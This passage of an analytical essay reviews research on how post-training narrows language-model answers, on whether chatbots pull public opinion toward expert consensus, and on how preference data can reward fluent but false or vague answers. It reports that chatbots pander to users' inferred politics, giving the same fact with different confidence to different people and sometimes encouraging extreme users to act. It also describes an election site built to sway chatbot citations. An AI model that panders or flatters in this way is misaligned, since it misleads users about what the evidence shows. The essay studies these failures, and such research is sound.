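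Part of the shift does not require preference tuning. Lake and colleagues also added three sample exchanges between a user and a helpful assistant to the base model's prompt, without changing the model. Its answers became more consistent in stance and more alike in wording. The average word overlap between two answers rose from 0.17 to 0.23, compared with 0.36 for the chat model. Writing like an assistant therefore seems to account for some of the sameness. When the prompt also included a summary of the chat model's own answer, the closest of the base model's five answers overlapped with that answer by 0.31, nearly as much as two chat answers overlap with each other. But the summary supplied the content, so this result shows that the base model can write such an answer, not that it would do so without the summary.

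Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the version tested was small. Lake and colleagues warn that larger or more extensively tuned models might behave differently.

### Which stage of training narrows answers

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied a much newer model, OLMo 3, after every stage of its training. They compared 13 saved versions of the 7B model on 15 tasks, collecting 16 answers to each prompt. For their main measure of diversity, they used a separate neural network to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then averaged the distances between pairs of answers. A score of zero would mean that all 16 answers had the same meaning.

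OLMo 3 comes in several lines that share one base model. The Think line reasons at length before answering, while the Instruct line answers directly. Both went through all three stages of OLMo 3's post-training, while a third line, RL-Zero, applied reinforcement learning straight to the base model. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks:

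| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning, which does not compare answers, caused the largest loss of variety in both full lines. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steeper fall in the Think line to its training examples, which came from only two other models. The Instruct line's examples came from a wider range of sources. Its fine-tuning also started from the Think model that had lost 62% of its variety, so this stage raised variety from 38% of the base level to 62%.

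The DPO column is harder to interpret, because each stage's effect depends on how much variety the previous stage left. DPO removed more than a third of the remaining variety in the Instruct line, but only about a tenth in the Think line. The researchers attribute this difference to the Think model having already collapsed, which left DPO little to remove. Neither figure measures what DPO would have done to a model that still had the base model's full range.

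The RL-Zero result suggests that reinforcement learning is not enough to cause a collapse in variety, even without a KL penalty. But these models stayed varied partly because they remained close to the base model in other ways. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for the finished Think model and 80% for Instruct.

The most relevant of the 15 tasks is PRISM, a collection of questions from people in 75 countries, many of them about contested values. Variety on PRISM fell by 78% in the Think line and by almost the same amount in the Instruct line. In the Instruct line, according to the researchers' full results, supervised fine-tuning removed about 65% of the base model's variety, DPO another 11% and reinforcement learning less than 2%. DPO's share of the loss was therefore even smaller on these questions than on average across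 the 15 tasks.

The 78% fall in the distance between answers does not measure the share of viewpoints lost. Some of the base model's variety on PRISM was surely rambling, since a judge model preferred the tuned models' answers more than 90% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues also used a program to measure contradictions between answers. By that measure, the Think model's answers contradicted one another almost as much as the base model's did, and the Instruct model's did so less. The researchers could not determine whether the remaining contradictions were real differences of opinion or incoherence, and they say their measures cannot identify which perspectives are lost.

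The loss is split differently between training stages in other models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) examined the older OLMo 2 on a story-writing task, using a measure of roughly how many plausible continuations a model has at each step. In the 7B model, supervised fine-tuning reduced this number by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13B model, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for fine-tuning. In a separate comparison of training methods, DPO reduced it by a further 7% to 8% after fine-tuning, as did PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF. No stage always causes the largest reduction, but preference tuning usually narrows a model somewhat beyond what fine-tuning has already done.

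### Separating lost errors from lost answers

If tuning mainly removes errors, the correct answers should remain about as varied as before. Karouzos and colleagues tested this on six tasks where a program can mark each answer right or wrong. They measured the average distance between all 16 answers, then between only the correct ones. If the second figure falls after tuning, the correct answers themselves have become less varied.

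The share of lost variety that was real narrowing differed greatly between tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it was less than 10%. The base model's programs differed widely from one another (an average distance of 0.41), but its correct programs differed much less (0.12), so most of the variety came from programs that did not work. On IFEval, which asks for writing that obeys checkable rules such as a minimum length, the share was 83.4%. The base model's correct answers were almost as varied as its answers overall, and the tuned models used a smaller part of that range. The share was 57% to 64% on three sets of mathematics problems and 38% on a second programming task. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that both sides of the dispute are right, in proportions that depend on the task.

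Contested questions probably resemble IFEval more than HumanEval, because they have many acceptable answers. But researchers can't do the same calculation for them, because it requires marking every answer right or wrong. People with different values don't agree on which answers are right, and the correct answer may be unknown when the evidence is thin. A researcher can use a judge's ratings of quality instead, as Lake and colleagues did, but the result then depends on the judge's preferences. If the judge marks unusual views down, the loss of those views will look like the removal of bad answers.

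One of the 15 tasks, TruthfulQA, has known answers, and its results count against the error-removal reading. It consists of questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception. In the Think line, variety on these questions fell by 79%, but accuracy on the first attempt did not improve, going from 10.0% in the base model to 8.6%. The base model gave at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on 28.5% of questions, compared with 19% to 20% for the finished Think and Instruct models, so tuning removed some correct answers. All the scores are very low, which may partly reflect strict marking, but the same marking applied to every model.

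Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, used two tasks to which Lake and colleagues' explanations barely apply. In one, they asked models which colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". No colour is a wrong answer, and a single colour code can't combine several viewpoints. The researchers ran each model 150 times to simulate a group of people, and measured how far the differences between simulated individuals exceeded the variation within each one. In the other task, models judged which of two animals, or which of two American politicians, was more similar to a third.

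The study compared pairs of 7B models, one preference-tuned (using human or AI judgements) and the other generally given only supervised fine-tuning. The preference-tuned models were less diverse in both tasks, although the Gemma models were a partial exception. The effect on colours was small, about half a point on a scale where people scored 15.8, and all the models fell far short of the human figure. In some pairs, the two models came from different developers, so their fine-tuning data may also have differed. The study still suggests that preference tuning can cause some narrowing unrelated to removing errors, but it can't show how large the effect is on a historical or political dispute.

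### Training data and the direction of the pull

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the stances several Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took as training progressed. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 value-laden questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly, in a direction that depended on the data. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points within the first tenth of the run. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, raised the neutral share by only one point and the supportive share by 15. Bhatia and colleagues think the WildChat models became neutral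 because GPT-3.5 was known for neutral answers and excessive refusals.

Preference tuning on standard datasets then had a smaller effect, which the researchers describe as minimal. In the results they report for one model, however, the share of neutral answers fell for all nine combinations of three topics and three tuning methods, by 5 to 24 points. On climate change, two of the methods increased the supportive share by 20 and 27 points. This complicates both accounts of tuning, because preference tuning neither pulled these answers toward the middle nor gathered more viewpoints into them.

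Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small effect to the preference data. In standard datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same stance and differ mainly in style or tone, so a model learns little from them about which stance to take. To test this, they created 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer was always preferred, DPO increased support on immigration by 53 points in the WildChat-trained Llama model. When the opposing answer was preferred, the model moved only part of the way, because it had rarely taken that stance before. PPO hardly changed the model in either case, which the researchers attribute to its KL penalty.

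These results limit how far the majority mechanism can explain central tendency. Preference tuning can make a view with a small majority appear in nearly every answer only if raters compare answers that express different views and the KL penalty is weak enough to let the model's answers shift. Ordinary preference data may often fail to meet the first condition. Typicality bias doesn't need that condition, because two answers with the same stance can still differ in how familiar they sound.

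When the training data favour one view, the method seems to matter less. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, always favouring the same side of a cultural divide such as individualism versus collectivism. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF all made the models choose that side increasingly often, even on topics left out of the training. Under supervised fine-tuning, the models chose it on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of one pass through the data. The experiment was deliberately one-sided and does not represent ordinary training, but it shows that a model can lose a viewpoint without any preference judgements.

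Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers more varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes fine-tuning four chat models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. It measures how often two answers from a model matched, and compares that with how often two people from the same demographic group agreed. Before this training, answers from three of the models typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. After about 3,000 human answers, all four models were typically within 10% of the human rate. But a small amount of data could widen the gap. On one survey, the model that started closest to the human rate rose to 2.2 times that rate before it recovered. On programming tasks, two models began with more varied solutions than human programmers, and fine-tuning reduced that variety.

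### How much of the narrowing is due to preference tuning

Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the narrowing in OLMo 3, probably because developers often take the training examples from a few existing chat models. A model trained on answers from two similar chat models learns something close to a single way of responding, rather than the variety it would learn from varied human answers.

This weakens the claim that preference tuning is responsible. Removing DPO from the Instruct recipe but keeping every earlier step would still leave a model with about a third of the base model's variety on PRISM. The typicality and majority mechanisms can't explain a loss that occurred before preference tuning. They may still be real, and the evidence from OLMo 2 and from Murthy and colleagues is consistent with preference tuning having an additional effect.

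Preference judgements may have had an indirect influence, though. GPT-3.5 wrote the assistant's side of WildChat, and GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 supplied some of the Instruct line's examples. All three had been through preference tuning. If raters' preferences taught those models to give familiar or neutral answers, a new model could learn to do the same by imitating them, and anyone comparing its training stages would attribute the result to supervised fine-tuning. A better test would fine-tune three copies of one base model on answers to the same contested questions. One copy would learn from answers written by people, one from answers by base models, and one from answers by preference-tuned models. If only the last copy gave narrow answers, that would be good evidence that earlier raters' preferences were the source.

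## The case for answers close to expert consensus

It may be good for millions of people to get much the same answer from a chat model, provided experts would endorse it. The philosopher Dan Williams defended this idea in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, a March 2026 essay on the blog Conspicuous Cognition. Williams argues that social media shifted influence from experts to the general public, including its prejudices, and that language models are shifting it back. Williams calls these models a "technocratising" force, a word that Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces to the essay.

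### Why convergence might be welcome

Williams builds on an argument by the journalist Dylan Matthews, whose *Pro-social media* divides communication technologies into those that push people's views of the world apart and those that bring them together. The printing press pushed views apart, partly because readers could compare texts and notice contradictions. American network television brought them closer. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the television sets in use at dinner time were showing one of three newscasts.

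Matthews groups social media with the printing press and language models with television, because a chat model treats everyone much the same until a user gives it context. The main example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, X users asked Grok whether Good had been trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that she had not, which annoyed many conservatives, and Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* reports that people on X now ask Grok thousands of times a day to check claims on subjects from refrigerant prices to an alleged plot to eliminate livestock.

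Matthews mostly predicts that models will bring people's beliefs closer together. Williams adds reasons for expecting those beliefs to be better ones. The argument can be set out like this:

1. Experts are right more often than the sources people would otherwise consult.
2. Language models mostly convey expert opinion, and commercial pressure gives developers a reason to keep it that way.
3. Models explain that opinion more patiently and politely than human experts do, so people are more likely to accept it.
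4. Therefore, as more people consult models, public opinion will become better informed.

The first premise is a comparison, so it can be true even if experts are often wrong. Whether it is true depends largely on what people would have consulted instead. Williams has social media in mind, and Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* found that people who post there are more likely than the general population to believe that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism. But some people would otherwise have used a search engine, and *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) found no advantage for chatbots over search. The premise also applies only to questions of fact, because expertise can't settle a conflict of values.

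Williams bases the second premise mainly on personal experience. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet, quotes Williams as calling the thesis "highly speculative" and saying that its strongest support is extensive use of the models. Burn-Murdoch offers firmer evidence on one point, reporting that chatbots almost never agreed with the claims about vaccines and rigged elections. Those are easy cases, though, because the evidence is plentiful and most popular sources agree with the experts. The premise is weakest on questions with little documentation, such as Rapa Nui's history, where only direct tests of correctness could support it.

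Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes the commercial argument that a company selling expert-level intelligence to everyone would damage its product by making it partisan or unreliable. The company would also risk its reputation and possibly face lawsuits. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, adds that developers build their models first for businesses, whose lawyers, bankers and consultants need accurate answers.

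These pressures work best when somebody notices the mistake. A law firm will notice an invented court case, and a programmer will notice code that fails. Hardly anyone loses money if a chatbot gives an outdated account of Easter Island, and on a contested question users may prefer the answer they already believed. MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* doubts that the incentives differ much from those of social media, citing "chatbaiting", in which a chatbot tries to keep the conversation going. Roper worries that the models are controlled by a few companies with no interest in challenging the powerful.

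The third premise is easier to accept. A model can answer a person's particular doubts about vaccines one at a time without getting tired or talking down to them, whereas people often find human experts condescending. MediaCat cites a 2024 study in which talking to an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The same patience would also make a mistaken consensus more persuasive, because it increases the effect of whatever the model says without making it more accurate.

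The economist Lionel Page expects nearly the opposite effect on experts. In *Power to the laypeople!* (2026), he predicts that AI will reduce their "intellectual market power". His opening example is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a COVID-19 treatment and answered critics by citing his credentials. The two predictions are compatible if we separate expert consensus from the authority of individual experts. A chatbot that reported the consensus on hydroxychloroquine would have made Raoult's credentials count for less.

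### Stating a consensus and staying balanced

A model can follow a policy of staying close to expert opinion only if experts broadly agree. Where they don't, or where the dispute is about values, the model needs a second rule. Developers have written both rules into their instructions.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to give balanced information on genuinely contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on heated political issues. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't welcome it. OpenAI's Model Spec gave similar guidance in its 2025 versions, before the company reorganised the document in October 2026. It told models to describe the significant views on a disputed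 topic fairly, explain how much support each had, and give them attention accordingly.

Both rules require the model to classify a question as settled or open. If it misclassifies the question, it either gives false balance on a settled matter or presents one side of a live dispute as fact. The Rapa Nui question falls between settled and open, so a sensible answer would indicate which view the research favors and how strongly.

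The major chatbots seem to differ in how often they present both sides of a political question. In June 2026, the Washington Post asked several of them more than two dozen political questions, with personalisation switched off and answers limited to 30 words. AInauten, a news site that summarised the results, reports that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only arguments classified as left-leaning, and that just one contained only right-leaning arguments. More than 90% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers included arguments from both sides. Sean Westwood, a political scientist whose earlier research the test was modelled on, told the Post that AI tools were not giving "a truly neutral representation" of policy debates, in a passage republished by Jewish World Review.

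The 30-word limit may have exaggerated the difference, because it leaves little room for a second position. A count of one-sided answers also can't show which model followed the rules better. Gemini's balance would be a fault on a factual question where one side has the better evidence, while GPT-5.5's one-sidedness would be a fault on a question of values. To score the answers properly, one would first have to decide whether each question had an expert consensus to report.

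### The Financial Times simulation

John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the Financial Times, tested the Williams and Matthews thesis in an analysis published on 28 March 2026. He used data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, including tens of thousands of responses to questions on policy and on social and political beliefs.

No real voters talked to the chatbots. According to James Rosen-Birch, who criticised the analysis in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch created simulated users, each of them played by a language model. Half were told what to believe on the basis of the survey, and half were not. They discussed political subjects with the leading chatbots, and Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's new position as

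new position = 0.8 × user's original position + 0.2 × chatbot's position

All the chatbots moved users away from the extremes on average. Grok moved them toward the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek moved them toward the centre-left by similar amounts.

Under the formula, one chatbot can make users on both wings less extreme while still pushing most people in one direction. Put opinions on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), and suppose a centre-left chatbot always answers at 4. A user at 10 moves to 8.8, and a user at 0 moves to 0.8. A user in the middle, at 5, moves left to 4.8. If the chatbot answered at 6, the user in the middle would move right to 5.2.

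Part of the simulation's result was assumed. If two users hear the same answer, the formula always shrinks the gap between their views by 20%, whatever the answer is. The simulation can therefore show where chatbots stand and whether they tell different users different things, but not how much a conversation changes anyone's mind. Burn-Murdoch took the 20% from a study of persuasion in *Science*. Rosen-Birch objects that the chatbots in that study were instructed to persuade people, unlike chatbots answering ordinary questions, and that a language model playing a voter may not respond as a voter would.

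Rosen-Birch also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, but this objection is weaker. Burn-Murdoch reports that the moderating effect remained when the chatbots had information about a user's political leanings, and after accounting for differences in which chatbots each party's supporters use.

If chatbots have different centres, opinion can converge only so far. Suppose a conservative at 9 talks only to a chatbot at 6, and a liberal at 1 talks only to a chatbot at 4. After one round, they are at 8.4 and 1.6, so the gap has fallen from 8 points to 6.8. If they kept talking and the formula kept applying, they would end up near 6 and 4, still about 2 points apart. Neither final position has to match the expert view, because each depends on the developer's choices. A chatbot that is central on average can also give strongly left-wing answers on some topics and strongly right-wing answers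 on others.

The centre of American politics may not suit other countries. In Denmark, the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) reports that popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for. Experts have no consensus on how to vote, so the case for deferring to them does not support this favouritism.

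### Answers that follow the user's politics

The convergence argument would fail if chatbots gave conservatives and liberals different answers. Matthews calls sycophancy the strongest reason to doubt it, but suspects that serious cases affect a minority of users after very long conversations.

Just before the American midterm elections, researchers at Princeton tested whether ChatGPT tailors its political answers to individual users. For the study, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their own accounts. The questions included where the candidates stood on corporate corruption, how tariffs had affected the country, and whom to vote for if the cost of living mattered most. Each account received each question four times,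 twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off.

The repeats matter because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing else changes. The researchers measured how much more the answers differed between memory on and memory off than between repeats under the same setting. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans) without being told which had used memory.

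With memory on, answers moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Regardless of direction, the extra difference in slant between answers with and without memory was 0.12 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The judges found only two outright recommendations in ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The slant came mainly from what the answers emphasised, since the sources and tone barely changed.

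Individual answers can shift more than this small average. One Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy received an answer rated 0 without memory. With memory, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. The audit could also understate tailoring, because ChatGPT may still see a user's name and approximate location when memory is off. These preliminary results suggest that, for ordinary questions, ChatGPT's answers to Democrats and Republicans still overlap heavily.

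Evidence from longer conversations seems to weaken the convergence argument. In *AI Pandering*, language models played users with various political outlooks and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with chatbots. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but the chatbots inferred it and adjusted how much they agreed, how confidently they stated the same facts and which news sources they recommended. In 60% to 90% of conversations, the chatbots moved toward the user's initial view. The effect was strongest with extreme personas, and some chatbots encouraged them to act on their views.

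A chatbot that shifts its answers toward each user can still bring users closer together. In Burn-Murdoch's formula, suppose a chatbot panders by answering at 8 to a user at 10 and at 2 to a user at 0. The users end up at 9.6 and 0.4, so they converge a little, though far less than with a neutral chatbot. Only a chatbot more extreme than its user would push that user further out. The percentage of conversations in which a chatbot gave ground doesn't show whether users converged or moved apart. But a chatbot that states the same fact with different confidence to different people is reporting expert opinion inaccurately to at least one of them, and Williams's argument fails for that user even if opinions converge.

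### How much readers' opinions change

Even an ideal chatbot would have little effect on people who rarely ask it about politics. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news, that AI will mostly reinforce their existing habits, and that lasting changes in public opinion will be hard to produce at scale. Kotran cites a 2026 Pew survey in which 42% of American adults said they used chatbots to search for information, but that figure covers searches on all subjects, not just politics.

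People may also encounter a model's views without asking it anything. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026), in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale*, studied models that generate, edit or add context to social media posts. The models consistently changed the slant of posts on contested topics, even when explicitly told to preserve the original meaning, and the resulting biases could spread through online networks. This influence doesn't fit Williams's picture of a patient tutor, because a reader who sees an edited post can't question the model about its evidence and may not know a model was involved.

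### When everyone consults the same source

Williams accepts that expert opinion is sometimes wrong and that losing diversity of belief could be dangerous. A group can become more error-prone even while each member becomes better informed. Suppose five people consult five different sources, each right 80% of the time, and the sources' mistakes are unrelated. A majority of the group will be wrong about 6% of the time. If all five switch to a single model that is right 90% of the time, each of them makes half as many mistakes, but all five are now wrong together 10% of the time.

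In practice, people's sources were never very independent. Five people who follow the same influencers also share those influencers' errors, and if the influencers are less accurate than the model, the five would be better off with the model. The risk of shared errors from relying on one model is greatest for groups that used to reason from different evidence, such as historians or juries, and smaller for people whose views already came from one feed.

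Using several chatbots offers less protection than it might seem to, because they can rely on the same web page, and a user can then mistake their agreement for confirmation. The Ballot Brief, an AI-built election site controlled by one man, was designed to influence chatbots' answers. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on voter guides from nonprofit organisations, but by the second round of tests it frequently linked to the site too.

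The overlap is only partial. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) traced what five models searched for and cited on the 2026 Senate races, and found that Grok drew heavily on the New York Times while Claude relied on Wikipedia. Both are mainstream sources, which fits the claim that models lean toward established opinion, but a mistake in one would not automatically appear in the other. Training data offers less protection against shared mistakes because, as Matthews points out, developers train their models on very similar collections of text.

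Network television shows how a consensus can fail. Matthews recalls that CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith in 1961 for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the American South. A few years later, the same opinions were acceptable on air. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) similarly argues that the networks' dependence on official sources fostered agreement on basic facts but also helped the government wage a war based on lies.

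The networks changed their position because outsiders kept arguing against it. A chat model can leave room for that kind of correction by stating the consensus, then the most serious dissent and the evidence for it. For a question about Rapa Nui, this would take two or three sentences. It only works if the model has information about the dissent and can distinguish a serious challenge from a popular myth.

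## Whether preference judgements reward fluent answers over true ones

The argument for consensus answers assumes that chat models pass on what experts have found. Preference tuning makes errors more likely whenever the preferred answer is less accurate than the rejected one, so it can move a model away from the experts if raters or reward models rate well-written false answers above true ones. Typicality bias is a milder problem because it affects the choice between equally correct answers.

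### When the preferred answer is false

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, sort preference pairs by whether each answer is factual or hallucinated, which means that it contains false or made-up claims. There are four combinations:

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | What training encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Hallucinated | Accuracy |
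| Factual | Factual | Other qualities, such as clarity |
| Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Other qualities, such as clarity |
| Hallucinated | Factual | The error |

In one hypothetical example, a user asks for the capital of Australia. A rater may prefer the confident but false reply that it is Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", to the correct one-word answer, "Canberra".

Nothing in DPO's formula depends on which answer is true. For each pair, training tries to minimise

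−log(1 / (1 + exp(−β × m)))

where m is the change since the start of training in the log-odds of giving the preferred answer rather than the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the model fits the rater's choice with 73% confidence when m reaches 10. At that point, the odds of the Sydney answer relative to the Canberra answer are about 22,000 times what they were.

Occasional random mistakes by raters may do little damage, because amplifying the majority view then still favours the truth. The danger is that false answers consistently win because they are longer or sound more assured. A model trained on many pairs like the Australian one might learn to write confident, elaborate answers even on questions where it knows much less, without learning anything false about Australia.

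### Correcting the mislabelled pairs

Chaduvula and colleagues tested this with the Skywork collection, about 80,000 preference pairs judged partly by people and partly by models. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled each answer as factual or hallucinated. They also had a language model add two or three subtle errors to correct answers, then balanced the kinds of pair, which left 45,000 pairs for training.

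Their method, F-DPO, changes standard DPO in two ways. It swaps the labels on any pair where the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual. It also subtracts a penalty, usually 100, from m whenever the preferred answer is factual and the rejected one is not. Standard DPO adjusts the model less as m grows, so with the penalty these pairs keep influencing training for longer.

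The researchers trained seven chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers to new prompts from 0 to 10 for factuality, and a score below 5 counted as a hallucination. For five of the models, the researchers also tried standard DPO with the labels swapped but without the penalty. The table gives the percentage of answers that counted as hallucinations:

| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | DPO with swapped labels | F-DPO |
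|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 17.6 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 26.0 | 15.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | not tested | 30.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | not tested | 11.6 |

Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in five models and lowered it in two. Both models that improved had started above 40%, so they may have had more to gain from any training on decent answers. The 0.8-point rise for Qwen2.5-14B may be noise, because repeated runs of the smallest model had a standard error of 0.7 points. The 5.6-point rise for Qwen2-7B is less likely to be noise. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 prompts, standard DPO raised the rate in six of the seven models, although most rates there were below 3%.

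The column for swapped labels is the best evidence that the misordered pairs caused the damage, because swapping changes only which answer counts as preferred. The researchers tried swapping on four models that standard DPO had harmed, and in all four it brought the hallucination rate back to about the starting level or below.

Standard DPO also raised the average helpfulness rating that GPT-4o-mini gave each of the seven models. Qwen2-7B's rating rose from 7.21 to 7.33 out of 10, while its hallucination rate rose by almost a third. This is consistent with preferences rewarding something other than accuracy. But the conflict between helpfulness and accuracy was avoidable, since F-DPO produced the highest helpfulness ratings for all seven models on the same prompts.

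F-DPO did not always work. Gemma-2-2B hallucinated less after F-DPO than after standard DPO, but still more than before either kind of training. On AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B was slightly less helpful and slightly less factual after F-DPO than before.

The experiment doesn't show how often raters prefer a false answer to a true one in ordinary data. The researchers chose the balance between the kinds of pair and added synthetic errors, so the share of misordered pairs in their training set may be unusually high. If so, standard DPO would do less harm in practice. All seven models had already been through instruction tuning, so the results concern a further round of DPO, not a base model's first.

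### What a model judge counts as factual

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results, so some of F-DPO's improvement may reflect closer agreement with that model rather than greater accuracy. The researchers compared a sample of its scores with human judgements and found a correlation of 0.8. This is reassuring for settled questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4o-mini is reliable on disputed ones.

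Under the scoring instructions, the judge checks whether an answer relies on "accepted facts". If the judge's training data on Rapa Nui mostly gives the popular account, it might treat the islanders' self-inflicted collapse as an accepted fact and mark down an answer based on the genetic evidence. The label-swapping rule would then turn a correct preference into an incorrect one. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for questions where the truth is ambiguous or changing, and that factuality labels may favour dominant sources at the expense of under-represented perspectives.

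An answer that is honest about uncertainty could also be labelled as hallucinated. Under the stricter instructions for labelling the training data, GPT-4o-mini must count an answer as hallucinated if it is vague, incomplete or unverifiable. An answer explaining that there are too few radiocarbon dates to choose between four hypotheses is accurate, but a careless judge could call it incomplete. The label is also all-or-nothing, so an answer that omits one caveat can get the same label as one that is wrong throughout.

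The judge sometimes seems to have scored something other than factuality. A model trained with standard DPO was asked for a mischievous guide to getting divorced without lawyers or the authorities noticing, and it wrote one in the style of an adventure story. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave it 1 out of 10 for factuality, mainly because it promoted illegal and unethical behaviour. If a judge can give objectionable content a low factuality score for being objectionable, it may also mark down unpopular positions on political or historical questions for being unpopular.

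### Vague answers and exaggerated preferences

Vague answers are hard to prove wrong. If an account of Rapa Nui makes five specific claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 59%. The
 statement "Environmental and social factors interacted in complex ways" is almost certain to be right, but it gives the reader little information. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that reward models may favour vagueness because vague statements are harder to falsify, so the training data penalise them less.

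The study tested vagueness and four other features: length, list formatting, jargon and agreement with the user. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions and rewrote each answer to increase the feature, for instance by replacing a few detailed claims with many general ones. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to reduce the feature again. The study compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people chose between the answers in each pair, and the majority choice became the human verdict.

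Four reward models trained on the Skywork collection then scored the same pairs. Their choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time on average across the five features, and more than half the time for vagueness and jargon. The reward models gave the vaguer answer the higher score in about 61% of pairs.

The features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward model tended to choose the answer with more of a given feature, while people had a slight tendency to choose the one with less.

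Reward models differ from people more in how they judge jargon than in how they judge lists. People seem to like lists. When only one of two answers in a sample of the training data was a list, the list won 65.5% of the time, and the reward models disagreed with people least about this feature. The preference for jargon in the training data was much weaker, at 54.4%. When the rewrites isolated jargon from an answer's other qualities, people chose the version with more jargon in only 20.9% of pairs, compared with 47.5% for the reward models. One likely reason is that jargon often accompanies expert content, which raters want, so the reward models learned to reward the jargon itself.

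Developers need better raters or better instructions if raters prefer bad answers, but if the reward model is exaggerating raters' preferences, they can correct it without collecting new human judgements. Bharadwaj and colleagues created extra training pairs in which the rejected answer was made vaguer, wordier or more technical, and trained reward models to rank that answer lower. This reduced the models' disagreement with people about vagueness by about 23 percentage points and barely changed their scores on a general test of reward models.

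Models, as well as people, supply the preferences used to train reward models. The Skywork collection contains labels from both. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) notes that people judged the pairs in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, while GPT-4-class models judged those in UltraFeedback and in the data for the Tülu 3 models. General-purpose models also have exaggerated preferences. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the more sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, while people did so about half the time. A dataset judged by such models may therefore contain the exaggeration before anyone trains a reward model on it.

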